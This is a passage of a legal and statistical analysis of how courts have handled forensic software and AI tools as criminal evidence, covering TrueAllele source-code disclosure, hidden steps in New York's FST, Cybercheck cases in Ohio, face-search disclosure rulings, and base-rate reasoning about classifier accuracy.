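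The comparison with five other programs was probably the government's best evidence. Programmers who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake, so similar results make a serious bug in TrueAllele alone improbable. Similar results are weaker evidence against errors that all the programs could share, such as a wrong estimate of the number of contributors. The comparison would also have been more convincing if someone other than Cybergenetics had run it.

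The court accepted that Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed validation studies, but the reviewers were anonymous and independent, and the defence could raise his involvement in cross-examination. Whether TrueAllele was generally accepted depended on which field was relevant. The defence's experts said that computer scientists and software engineers did not accept it, but the court held that the relevant field was forensic DNA identification and noted that about 400 organisations had used the program.

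Bove agreed with nearly all of *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), in which the Sixth Circuit had held STRmix reliable. The Ninth Circuit had been more sceptical in *United States v. Russell* (2024), a nonprecedential ruling. The trial judge in that case had admitted STRmix results without a *Daubert* hearing. The Ninth Circuit relied on a draft report from NIST. In the final report, NIST dropped one criticism that the court had quoted, but still said that too little public data existed for an independent assessment of such programs. The Third Circuit replied that *Daubert* had never made such outside assessment decisive.

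The Third Circuit reviewed the ruling for abuse of discretion, so it held only that the trial judge was entitled to admit the evidence. But it also wrote that TrueAllele's method has "adequate scientific foundations to be used in federal trials", and trial judges in its three states will probably accept that statement.

### State courts and *Pickett*

Most state courts had reached the same result earlier, including those that use Frye. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code. The judges noted that a defence declaration already showed an understanding of the method, and that patents and published articles described it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng object in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) that programmers can implement one method in many ways, and that a description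 of the method doesn't reveal details such as where they set a threshold. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court held that TrueAllele was generally accepted and likewise did not require disclosure of the code.

The leading decision in favor of disclosure is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey. In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They chased and arrested both men, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis linked Pickett to the mask. The samples from the guns were too poor for ordinary analysis, so the state turned to Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver. It did not link the other man to any of the samples.

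The defence asked for the source code before cross-examining Perlin. He replied that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish. Cybergenetics offered an inspection on harsh terms. A company representative would supervise the expert, cameras would record the visit, the expert could take notes only by hand, and any breach would bring an automatic $1 million fine. The company later relaxed some conditions but kept the handwritten-notes rule and the expert's broad liability. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, objected that he needed to run the code as well as read it.

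The trial judge sided with the state, but the Appellate Division reversed, finding that Pickett had shown a "particularized need" for the code and the records of its development. It held that a defendant who shows such a need may have them under a protective order. In judging that need, a court should consider whether expert evidence supports the request, how specific the request is, how to protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts of the case.

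The judges' reasons conflict with *Anderson* on two points. They thought a program like TrueAllele belongs partly to computer science, so acceptance among DNA specialists was not enough. They also gave much less weight to the developer's own studies. Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies then available and had advised on the seventh. No study had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method, a check that a presidential advisory council had called for in 2016. Eighteen other courts had refused disclosure, but the judges called those decisions a "house of cards" because they found that the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony and on each other.

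The *Pickett* judges relied on one weak authority, the trial court's decision in *Gissantaner*, which they cited for the importance of independent review. The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision the following month.

Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) lists more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele after a challenge, and nine appeals decided in its favour. The company omits *Pickett*, perhaps because that appeal concerned disclosure rather than admission. Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over disclosure of the source code, and courts refused to order it in 21.

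| Test in force | Refused | Ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Frye, state courts | 12 | 1 (*Pickett*) |
| Georgia's own test, similar to Frye | 4 | 0 |
| Virginia's hybrid test | 2 | 1 (*Watson*) |
| Daubert, state courts | 3 | 0 |
| Daubert, federal courts | 0 | 1 (*Ellis*) |

The survey appears to miss *Anderson*, since it lists no federal refusal. Including it would bring the count to 22 refusals in 25 cases. Cen and colleagues conclude that the choice between Frye and Daubert makes little difference to disclosure. The figures fit that view, but only four of the 24 cases arose under Daubert, and few of the rulings are independent observations because courts copy one another's reasoning. Cen and colleagues also suggest, cautiously, that judges may be growing more willing to order disclosure, because the three orders are among the more recent rulings. But in *Anderson*, which came after *Pickett*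 and *Ellis*, the court refused disclosure.

### What auditors found in New York's program

The *Pickett* judges were especially struck by the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner had built for its own use. The office began using FST on cases in April 2011. That same month, it took the program offline for maintenance and changed how it calculated likelihood ratios. From then on, FST ignored a locus whenever the frequencies of the alleles found there added up to at least 97 per cent in any of four reference populations. The program did not indicate this to its users, and the office's publications did not mention it.

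For more than five years, defence teams asked for an expert review without success. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the office to produce the code, and Adams, the expert who later worked on *Pickett*, found the hidden step. By then the office had used FST in more than 1,300 cases. The office later announced that it would phase out the program.

In *The Right To Confront Your Accuser* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar, Adams and colleagues measured the step's effect. It took effect in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7 per cent, and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. But in simulated three-person mixtures, on average, ignoring a locus helped the suspect if six alleles appeared there and hurt the suspect if five did.

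FST had passed several validation studies. At least one seems to have come before the change, so the office may have used a different program from the one it validated. New testing might have exposed the difference, but only if someone had known to order it.

STRmix, the other example in *Pickett*, is a weaker argument for reading code. Two computer scientists said in a brief that independent examination of the code had uncovered at least thirteen coding faults, one of which affected 60 criminal cases and led to new likelihood ratios in 24. But the Appellate Division accepted the state's point that testing had revealed the errors first. STRmix (2021) objected soon afterwards that some of the briefs' statements about its software were incorrect.

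### What testing can miss

Perlin told Forensic Magazine that people learn how a car works by driving it, not by reading its blueprints. "Lawyers read, scientists test," he said. He is right that nobody can work out a program's error rate by reading its code. But a likelihood ratio, unlike a stalled car, can be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

Nobody knows what the correct ratio is. A tester who mixes the DNA of three volunteers knows who is in the mixture, but not whether the ratio for the first volunteer should be 11 million or 11 trillion. Either answer would count as a success. Such validation studies are therefore good at detecting when a program includes the wrong people, but much worse at detecting when it overstates the strength of the evidence. Testers can check modest ratios by counting how often non-contributors reach them, but checking a ratio of 11.5 trillion this way would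 take trillions of comparisons.

Testing can also miss rare faults. If a program makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. If Anderson's experts had made one comparison with each of the 27,000 extra profiles and found no errors, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 9,000. Software can behave differently on either side of a threshold, so good results on one set of samples may be a poor guide to results on the next. Any large study would have crossed FST's threshold many times, but the testers would have seen only a plausible number, with no warning that the program had thrown some of the data away.

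Someone reading the code can see the threshold whether or not a test crosses it, so inspection is the surer way to find a step that the documentation omits, or to confirm that the program follows the published method. It can also show which way the programmers' assumptions shift the result. But it takes a great deal of skilled work. In *Caneiro*, a 2025 New Jersey case, computer scientists for the defence told Judge Lemieux that a comprehensive review of STRmix was essential, but none of them had completed one for the hearing. He admitted the results after twelve days of testimony and argument. A disclosure order is of little use to a defendant who cannot pay an expert to review the code.

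Reading a program's code and testing it are also less separate than Perlin's slogan implies. Adams wanted to run TrueAllele's code because an expert with the code can test one step at a time and see where a number comes from, while a person with only the finished program sees just the inputs and outputs.

Outside testing is most convincing when independent testers run the same version that produced the evidence on many samples that resemble the one in the case and have known answers. It works better for a program whose answers are either right or wrong, such as whether two photographs show the same person, than for one that reports how strong the evidence is. Anderson's lawyers could have met some of these conditions, since they had a working copy and the data from the case, but they could not confirm that TrueAllele did only what its algorithm described. The change log may have helped with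 this, although a vendor decides what goes into its log. A complete and accurate log for FST would have led an expert straight to the change of April 2011.

### Trading one kind of access for another

Cen and colleagues want courts to stop treating access as all or nothing. They list seven things that an AI company usually has and its opponent lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs of how people use it, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A party can often make up for having less of one by having more of another. For example, a party who cannot see inside a model might learn as much from good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests.

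They are responding to a circular demand that they see across AI litigation, including a challenge to a secret sentencing score in *State v. Loomis*. The company says its opponent has not shown why access is necessary, but the opponent cannot show this without access. They call the result the "privatization of proof". Anderson's complaint partly fits this pattern. A defendant who has not seen the code can only speculate about its faults, but one of Anderson's experts had seen some of it.

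Their remedy is a test in three steps. A judge first asks whether the party could already prove its point with what it has, or could not prove it even with everything the company has. If either is true, the request fails. The judge then compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the party reproduce the basis of its legal claim. The request passes if

(benefit of the requested access ÷ its risk to the company) ≥ (benefit of the baseline access ÷ its risk to the company).

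Finally, the company may propose a substitute, such as supervised testing, if it would serve the party's purpose equally well and keep the ratio at least as high. A company that refuses to disclose under any conditions may instead agree to let the jury draw an unfavourable conclusion from its refusal.

The second step could favour secrecy more than its designers seem to intend. Suppose a working copy of a program is worth 6 to the defence and carries a risk of 1 to the vendor, while the source code is worth 12 and carries a risk of 4. Dividing value by risk gives the working copy a score of 6 and the source code a score of 3. The defence would lose its request for the code, although it would learn twice as much from it. If the baseline puts little burden or risk on the vendor, hardly anything more revealing can match its ratio. In their example of a lawsuit over hiring software, Cen and colleagues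 expect a request for complete source code to fail.

The test also needs some adjustment for criminal trials. A defendant who challenges evidence is not bringing a legal claim, so a judge would have to choose another baseline, perhaps the least access needed to check the prosecution's assertion that the program is reliable. It is also unclear how to measure a trade-secret risk and a benefit to the defence in the same units.

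Even without the formula, a judge can apply the idea of substitution by asking what the defence hopes to find. If the defendant suspects that a program includes too many innocent people, a working copy and a large set of known samples may be better than the code. If the defendant suspects a hidden step like the one in FST, a working copy is a poor substitute, and the judge should want the code or at least a complete record of every change.

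### Samples outside the tested range

Validation studies can also lead courts to exclude evidence. Before a laboratory uses a DNA program on real cases, it must run its own validation study, partly to find the range of samples for which the program gives acceptable results. That range may be defined by the number of contributors, the total amount of DNA or each person's share of it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal courts in *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston* excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratories' studies had established. In *United States v. Lewis*, a court admitted some results and excluded others after a similar analysis.

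The defence can make this kind of argument without the source code. It compares the sample in the case with the laboratory's validation report and asks whether the expert has reliably applied the method to the facts, as Rule 702 requires. But the argument works only if the laboratory has stated the limits of its validation.

A standard called ASB 018 is supposed to help with that. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published it in 2020 to govern validation studies of DNA-mixture software. The trial judge in *Anderson* counted compliance with it in the government's favour. At the hearing, the government had offered Cybergenetics' own summary of its compliance, and the Third Circuit left the defence's disagreements with that summary for cross-examination.

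Jin and colleagues compared five validation reports on STRmix, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida, with the standard's requirements and stated aims. All five complied if the requirements were read permissively. Three were older than the standard, which suggests that a laboratory could satisfy it without changing what it already did.

None of the laboratories ruled out any type of sample because of the failures it observed. The standard refers to determining a system's "limitations" but does not require a laboratory to write them down. It also calls for laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of misjudging the number of contributors, but they can do both with very little testing.

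Some of the studies were easier than real casework. In Maryland and Palm Beach, the testers gave the program the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a criminal case has to estimate. One of the New York studies used estimates, and the analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures. The program then gave several true contributors to such mixtures ratios that wrongly supported excluding them. The Colorado report carries the copyright of STRmix's developer, and a memo in it indicates that the developer supplied the study's summary and data.

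Maryland's laboratory found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent. It concluded that the program had performed "as expected", but it had never stated what results it expected. The highest false positive rate is 260 times the 0.005 per cent that the government cited for TrueAllele in *Anderson*. An error rate means little without a description of the kind of sample tested, and these two rates come from different samples and different programs, so they do not show that TrueAllele is the better product.

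In New York, the laboratory wrote that some false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". This claim has some merit, because a stranger who happens to share many alleles with a real contributor fits the data well, and a properly working program should give that stranger a likelihood ratio above 1. But it makes no difference to a defendant who is that stranger whether the software or the sample is to blame, and the laboratory could have warned against using the program on samples where such matches are likely.

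The study has its own limits. The researchers found only these five reports in the public repository they searched, although 91 American laboratories use STRmix. They also deliberately read the standard as loosely as possible to see what it would allow. Adams and another co-author often testify as experts in cases about this kind of software. But anyone can check the main finding against the published reports.

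The argument from *Ortiz* could unintentionally put careful laboratories at a disadvantage. A laboratory that sets limits may lose its evidence when a sample falls outside them, while one that sets no limits gives the defence nothing to compare the sample with. Judges could correct this by admitting a result only after the prosecution states the tested range.

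## What has happened when suspect-finding AI was offered as evidence?

The prosecutors in *Anderson* could cite 42 validation studies of TrueAllele. Juries in Akron, Ohio, heard evidence from Cybercheck, a program that purports to place named people at crime scenes, after far less scrutiny. In two murder trials there, its inventor testified about where the defendant had been, and the defence did not challenge the program's reliability until the appeal. When other defendants asked to see the software, the dispute was over who had to produce it, and the appeals court never decided whether the software worked.

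### What Cybercheck claimed to do

Adam Mosher created Cybercheck and runs Global Intelligence, the company behind it. He testified about the method at the trial of Adarus Black, and the Ohio Court of Appeals' *State v. Black* (2024) summarises his testimony. The program builds a "cyber profile" of a person from identifiers such as an email address and social media accounts. Smartphone apps constantly look for open wireless networks and try to connect to them. If Cybercheck can tie an attempted connection to someone's profile, it reports that the person was near the physical location of that network's equipment. Mosher said this worked even for prepaid phones with no subscriber on record.

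*State v. Mahdi* (2023), an Ohio Court of Appeals decision, says that he had put the tool's precision at about 25 metres at an earlier trial. Phone company records usually place a phone only within the area a cell tower serves. A tool that could place it in a particular shop, without the phone or the company's records, would be very useful to detectives.

The method works only if several things are true, and Mosher's account, as the court summarises it, covers only some of them. Somebody must have recorded the attempted connection and kept the record until police asked for it, and Cybercheck must have been able to obtain it. The record must also contain something that identifies the suspect. A phone looking for Wi-Fi normally sends out a hardware number, not its owner's email address, and many modern phones change that number regularly to prevent tracking. A defence expert would therefore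 want to see the original record of each connection before examining any algorithm.

At Black's trial, Mosher claimed to place the defendant within a few feet of the crime scene with more than 90 per cent accuracy, according to a Business Insider report quoted in The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool*. That figure would be an error rate if it meant that nine in ten of the program's locations are correct, but it could instead mean that the program gave this one location a score of 90 on its own scale.

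The claim would be fairly easy to test. Volunteers could carry phones around a city for a week while a GPS device recorded their movements, and Mosher could then say where they had been. The testers would also need to ask about people who were never near the chosen places, because Cybercheck's worst possible mistake would be to place an innocent person at the scene. In Black's case, the police gave Mosher the suspect's phone numbers, and he looked for where the suspect had been around the time of the murder. A fair test would keep him from knowing the expected answer.

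### Two murder convictions

Salah Mahdi stood trial for killing a police informant, who was shot eight times in an Akron barbershop just before 6.50 one August evening. A detective used phone company records to show that Mahdi's phone was near the shop at 5.30 p.m. and had moved elsewhere by 7.13. Mosher testified that Mahdi's phone and the barber's had been close to each other and to the shop at several points between 6.30 and 6.45. The jury convicted Mahdi, and the judge sentenced him to 28 years to life.

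On appeal, Mahdi argued that the judge should have held a Daubert hearing without being asked, or that his lawyer had been incompetent not to ask for one. Either argument required him to show that Mosher's testimony had affected the verdict. The Ohio Court of Appeals found that he had not shown this, because the prosecution had substantial other evidence. A man wounded in the shooting had picked out Mahdi's photograph sixteen months later, although he refused to discuss it at trial. DNA on a shell casing was consistent with that of Mahdi's mother, with whom he lived. Someone had also deleted the record of his video calls with his brother around the time of the murder.

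The judges added that the phone company's records put Mahdi's phone near the shop "shortly before the murder". According to the times in their opinion, this was an hour and twenty minutes before the murder. Cybercheck provided the only evidence the opinion describes of the phone's location during the last twenty minutes.

In Black's case, a gunman in a passing Camaro killed an eighteen-year-old woman at a road junction. Police knew who was driving, and the main question was whether Black was the passenger who fired. Mosher's report placed Black and the driver together at a party before the shooting, near the junction when it happened, and back at the party afterwards. Black pointed out that no witness had seen him in the Camaro and no camera had filmed him there. The jury convicted him of murder, and his sentence was 18 years to life.

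Black's lawyers had not objected to Mosher's evidence at trial, so the appeals court would reverse only for plain error, meaning an obvious mistake that changed the result. The court assumed, without deciding, that the testimony was improper, but upheld the conviction. Witnesses had seen the two men leave the party together to buy a T-shirt and return together. Cameras had recorded the car for much of the trip, and nothing suggested that the driver had picked up anyone else. Black had then avoided arrest for about 19 months.

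Some of the jurors later said that they would not have convicted Black without Mosher and his report, according to the Business Insider account in The Week. Appeals courts do not normally consider what jurors say after a trial, partly because verdicts would otherwise never be final. Judges have to estimate from the transcript what the jury would have done without the disputed evidence. If the jurors' account is right, the judges' estimate in Black's case was wrong. That is plausible, because the other evidence made Black a likely passenger, but it was Mosher's evidence that put him at the junction.

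### Orders to hand over the software

Other defendants challenged Cybercheck before trial. In May 2023 prosecutors gave Javion Rankin, who was awaiting trial for aggravated murder, a Cybercheck report that placed his cyber profile near the scene close to the time of the killing. His lawyers asked for the software, the algorithms, the sources Mosher had used and the data behind the report's "accuracy and strength values". They also asked for a list of the cases in which Mosher had testified as an expert. They said they needed this to prepare a possible Daubert challenge.

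The trial judge ordered the state to hand over the software and all the data and methods used in the report. Prosecutors did not appeal. They replied that they had provided, or would provide, everything except the algorithms, which they did not have and could not obtain. Eight days later the judge excluded the Cybercheck evidence.

In *State of Ohio v. Javion D. Rankin* (2024), an opinion by Judge Carr, the appeals court reversed that ruling. Ohio's discovery rule lets a judge exclude evidence that a party has failed to disclose, but the judge must choose the least severe penalty that serves the rule's purpose. The trial judge had hardly discussed this. Instead, the judge had examined Mosher's credibility and tried to reproduce the report's findings with Google searches, putting pictures of the results in the order, although judges may not gather their own evidence. The appeals court sent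 the case back for the trial judge to apply the discovery rule properly and left the original disclosure order alone.

The judge's attempt to reproduce the result was sensible, since the report described Cybercheck as an "Open-Source Intelligence Framework", a term that usually refers to information anyone can find. But neither side had a chance to question the attempt. At a Daubert hearing, an expert could have tried to reproduce the result and been cross-examined about it.

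A second exclusion failed for a different reason. Prosecutors believed that a man had murdered a brother of Demonte and Demetrius Carr, and that the two had killed him the next day. A Cybercheck report placed the man near the first murder and the Carrs near the second. Demonte's lawyers wrote to the prosecution in June 2023 asking for the program's data and code, but the brothers did not ask the court to order disclosure until two weeks before trial.

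Mosher testified at the hearing. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals in *State v. Carr* (2024), he had offered in another pending case to spend days showing the defence's experts how the algorithms worked. He would not "blindly send [that information] off, even under a protective order". The trial judge gave the prosecution 48 hours to produce the material, and excluded the Cybercheck evidence when it did not.

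The appeals court called this an abuse of discretion. Nobody had subpoenaed Mosher, and the trial judge had not considered postponing the trial, holding a Daubert hearing or finding out whether a meeting with Mosher would be enough. The 48-hour deadline looks unreasonable, but Mosher had just said under oath that he would not send the material out even with a court's protection, so the trial judge had some reason to doubt that a delay would help. A meeting might not have helped much either, since watching a demonstration is not as good as testing a working copy.

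Ohio prosecutors must disclose what they have and what is "reasonably available" to them, which does not usually include a private company's files. But Cybercheck is made only for law enforcement, and the court said there was an argument for treating the company as an instrument of the state. Its software would then count as reasonably available to prosecutors, even if it never left the company's computers. The judges did not decide the question, which could matter well beyond Ohio. In *Anderson*, by contrast, the federal court held that *Daubert* did not entitle the defence to the vendor's source code.

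In Ohio, Mahdi and Black lost partly because they had not challenged Cybercheck at trial. Rankin and the Carrs said they could not prepare a challenge without the software, and the appeals court then counted the Carrs' failure to ask for a Daubert hearing against them. Their lawyers could have asked for a reliability hearing before seeing any code, because the burden of proof is on the prosecution. Mosher would then have had to describe his testing.

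The Week reports that a New York judge barred Cybercheck because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. New York applies the Frye test, so prosecutors had to show that scientists accepted the tool, and an inventor's description of his own product was not enough to show that.

The Carrs' lawyers also challenged Mosher's credibility. They gave the court emails, affidavits and a transcript from another Akron case to cast doubt on his qualifications, his experience and his sworn testimony elsewhere. This kind of attack matters more when only the inventor can explain how a program reached a result and nobody else can repeat it, because the jury is then relying largely on the inventor's word. It would matter less for TrueAllele, which hundreds of organisations have used.

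Prosecutors can avoid a ruling on whether the program's results are admissible by leaving them out of the trial. New York state police used Cybercheck in the investigation that led to the arrest of a man named Holley for the murder of Megan McDonald. The special prosecutor, Julia Cornachio, told News 12, a local television channel, that she had "not relied" on the Cybercheck evidence to date. Holley's lawyer said he would fight any attempt to use it.

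### Face searches and the other candidates

Prosecutors rarely offer a face search as proof, so most disputes over the technology have been about disclosure. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court considered what the defence may learn about the other people the software returned besides the defendant.

Undercover officers in Jacksonville bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they did not know, and one of them secretly photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the picture through a face-search system and sent the officers a photograph of Willie Allen Lynch, whom they identified as the seller. The system had marked Lynch's picture with one star, but the analyst did not know how many stars were possible. Lynch said the police had the wrong man. A jury convicted him, and he received eight years in prison.

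On appeal, Lynch argued that prosecutors should have given him the other photographs on the candidate list. He relied on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose evidence that helps the defence if it could affect the outcome. The Florida judges rejected the argument because Lynch could not show that the other people looked like him. They also noted that the jurors had compared the officer's photograph with Lynch himself and with other pictures of him.

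The jury's comparison is a reasonable answer to the claim that the software alone convicted Lynch, but a weaker answer to his request for the list. Because face searches return lookalikes, a jury may well see a likeness even when the police have the wrong man. Another candidate might have looked just as similar and been known to sell drugs on the same street. Lynch needed the photographs to find out whether such a person existed, but the court would not order a new trial over them unless he could say something about who was in them.

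New Jersey's Appellate Division reached a very different result in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Detectives investigating an armed robbery at a shop had a still image from security video. A state intelligence centre searched for the face and found no match. The detectives then sent material to the New York Police Department, where an examiner named Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Witnesses later picked his photograph from an array.

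Arteaga's lawyers asked what software the examiner had used, how it worked and how often it made mistakes. They also asked for the image that the police submitted, any edited versions, the other candidates and the examiner's qualifications. The trial judge refused, but the appeals court reversed and ordered disclosure, relying on *Brady* and *Pickett*, the New Jersey decision on TrueAllele's source code. The court reasoned that because the technology was so new, nobody could tell whether the information would help Arteaga until his lawyers had seen it.

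Much of what Arteaga asked for concerned a single search. His lawyers would need records of that search to find out whether an examiner had edited the picture or passed over a stronger candidate, because source code would not show this. A police department can supply such records without exposing a vendor's trade secrets. The failed search in New Jersey also helped the defence, because it raised the question of what New York had done differently.

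Timing explains part of the difference between the two cases. Arteaga appealed before trial, when the court could just ask whether the material was relevant to his defence. Lynch appealed after a jury had convicted him, so he had to show that the missing photographs might have changed the verdict. Even so, the New Jersey judges treated Arteaga's ignorance of the material as a reason to order disclosure, while the Florida judges counted a similar ignorance against Lynch.

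Neither court decided whether a jury could hear that a computer had matched the defendant's face. A New York trial judge addressed that question in *People v. Reyes* (2020), a burglary case in which a face search had led a detective to the defendant. The judge wrote that experts did not agree such matches were reliable enough to identify a defendant at trial. But the judge said police could still use them to find a suspect, much as they use an anonymous tip, and did not suppress the evidence that followed. The prosecution had not planned to tell the jury about the match, so the remark about reliability did not decide the case.

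### What decided each case

| Case | Result | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|
| Mahdi (Cybercheck) | Conviction upheld | Other evidence of guilt |
| Black (Cybercheck) | Conviction upheld | Other evidence of guilt |
| Rankin (Cybercheck) | Exclusion reversed | The judge's own research |
| Carr brothers (Cybercheck) | Exclusion reversed | Too severe a penalty for non-disclosure |
| New York ruling (Cybercheck) | Evidence barred | Reliability and acceptance |
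| Holley (Cybercheck) | No ruling on admissibility | Prosecutor had not relied on it |
| Lynch (face search) | Conviction upheld | Disclosure |
| Arteaga (face search) | Disclosure ordered | Disclosure |
| Reyes (face search) | Evidence not suppressed | Use as a lead only |

Only the New York ruling on Cybercheck excluded a tool's results because the prosecution had failed to show that they were reliable. A single trial judge made that ruling, and other courts need not follow it. It does not prove that Cybercheck gives wrong answers, and the convictions in Ohio are not evidence of the tool's accuracy. In Black's case, the court assumed that Mosher should not have testified and upheld the verdict anyway.

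The decisions are also a poor sample of criminal cases generally. All four Ohio appeals came from one county and went to the same appeals court. A defendant who is acquitted has no reason to appeal and the prosecution cannot, so a case in which a tool's results failed to convince the jury may leave no published opinion. Guilty pleas end many other cases before anyone argues about the evidence. Public defenders have complained that prosecutors and software companies withdraw a program's results once a judge allows the defence to examine it closely, which removes some of the weakest evidence before a court can rule on it.

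Some defendants never learn that there was an AI tool to challenge. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor at Berkeley, told The Hill in *How AI risks creating a ‘black box’* that prosecutors in most jurisdictions need not tell the judge or the defence that they used AI. The number of reported cases therefore can't show how often police rely on these tools or how often the tools identify the wrong person. Lynch and Arteaga could at least ask for the candidate list because they knew someone had run a search.

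## How would a suspect-ranking classifier fare on each factor?

Judges have ruled on the reliability of very few suspect-ranking tools, so invented cases show most clearly what Frye and Daubert would require of them. Even for face recognition, no court has carried out a rigorous Daubert analysis and then admitted a match as proof of identity, according to *When AI Becomes Evidence*, by the retired judge MacKenzie (2026). In three invented trials, prosecutors want the jury to hear about the following results.

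- A face search. A shop's ceiling camera filmed a robbery. Police compared a still from the video with ten million driving-licence photographs, using a vendor's closed program set to return 20 candidates. An examiner picked out the defendant, who was fourth on the list.
- A score for a named person. Someone shot a man outside a bar. A police program that estimates the risk of involvement in gun violence had already ranked the defendant among the 400 riskiest people in the city.
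- A facial-trait classifier. A program examined photographs of a million people and labelled the defendant, now on trial for plotting an attack, a "terrorist". Its vendor, like Faception, advertises 80 per cent accuracy.

### Can anyone test it, and has anyone?

A vendor can keep its code secret and still let outsiders test a working copy, as happened in *Anderson*. Roth argues in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* that software suits testing because its programming can stay the same from case to case, so testers can measure its accuracy under various conditions before any trial. Cross-examination is less useful because a programmer who testifies can explain a particular result only in general terms. Roth wants courts to admit software results only if the software has undergone independent stress testing.

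The face search would do best on this factor, because testers can easily collect photographs of people whose identities they know. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes such a test for the British government. The laboratory added pictures of 401 volunteers to about 180,000 police custody photographs, then ran 3,513 searches with other pictures of the same volunteers, and the program ranked the right person first every time.

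Researchers could also test the person score by saving everyone's score, waiting 18 months, and counting how many high scorers had shot someone or been shot. This would test the forecast, but not whether the score can identify who fired a particular gun on a particular night.

A fair test of the trait classifier would need photographs of many proven terrorists, and of comparable innocent people taken with similar cameras in similar settings. Terrorists are rare, so any developer would struggle to find enough photographs of them. Faception claims to have recognised nine of the 11 Paris attackers, a hit rate of 82 per cent, but with so few faces the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 98 per cent.

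### Has anyone published and reviewed the evidence?

Peer reviewers normally read a paper without running the program it describes. A judge therefore needs to know whether the published work examined the program police used, with the settings they used.

The prosecutor in the face-search case could cite a large scientific literature. Much of it concerns open programs such as ArcFace, which researchers can run themselves, while NIST tests vendors' prototypes. There may be nothing published on the version that searched the licence photographs.

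The evidence on human examiners is less encouraging. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which professionals saw the eight passport photographs that an older program had rated most similar to a picture. They detected the right person about 70 per cent of the time. In another study, a more accurate program made the examiners' task harder because the wrong candidates it returned were more convincing. An examiner in the robbery case chose the fourth candidate over the first three, so these studies matter as much as any test of the software.

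The prosecutor could cite RAND's evaluation of Chicago's list to support the person score, but that evaluation covered only the list's first version and did not test its predictions. The trait classifier's vendor has published no study.

### What "80 per cent accurate" means in a crowd

A classifier's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of offenders it flags, and specificity is the share of innocent people it does not flag. *More on Semrau* (2012), a post on a forensic-science law blog, welcomed a federal appeals court's recognition that describing accuracy requires two numbers.

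The trait classifier's vendor gives only one accuracy figure, 80 per cent. The most natural reading is that sensitivity and specificity are both 80 per cent. If ten of the million people the classifier examined are terrorists, it would be expected to flag eight of them, along with about 200,000 people who are not terrorists.

| | Terrorists | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 199,998 | 200,006 |
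| Not flagged | 2 | 799,992 | 799,994 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is a terrorist is 8 ÷ 200,006, or 0.004 per cent (about one in 25,000). A jury that heard "80 per cent accurate" might well think the chance was 80 per cent.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. The program flags 80 per cent of terrorists and 20 per cent of innocent people, so a terrorist is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person. Before the test, the odds that a person was a terrorist were 10 to 999,990, or about 1 to 100,000. Multiplying by four gives the odds for a flagged person, about 1 to 25,000. For half of the flagged people to be terrorists, the program would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000, which at the same sensitivity means wrongly flagging only about one innocent person in 125,000.

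Overall accuracy would be an even worse guide. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 999,990 of the million people, which makes it 99.999 per cent accurate.

Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives a similar example, in which 10,000 government employees, including ten spies, take a lie detector test. At a threshold that catches eight spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A stricter threshold cuts the false alarms to 39 but lets eight spies pass. The council assumed a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs supported.

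A likelihood ratio of 4 could still be of some use in a small group, though the defendant in the invented case came from a group of a million. If other evidence had narrowed the suspects to five people, one of them guilty, a flag would raise the chance that the flagged person was the offender from 20 to 50 per cent. This assumes that the program is as accurate among those five as the vendor says, and that its result does not merely repeat what police already knew.

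### Ten lookalikes in ten million photographs

Face recognition makes far fewer mistakes per comparison. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, give 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, as an example of its false positive rate with good photographs. They compare this with 0.1 per cent for fingerprint comparison and 1.01 per cent for firearm comparison, but note that critics have faulted the methods of the studies behind these figures. They conclude that face recognition is substantially more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in poor conditions.

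That comparison can mislead a court, because a search of a database makes so many comparisons. An examiner who compares a bullet with one suspect's gun has one chance to make a false match. If one in a million is the rate for each pair of faces, a search of ten million photographs should produce about ten false matches:

10,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 10

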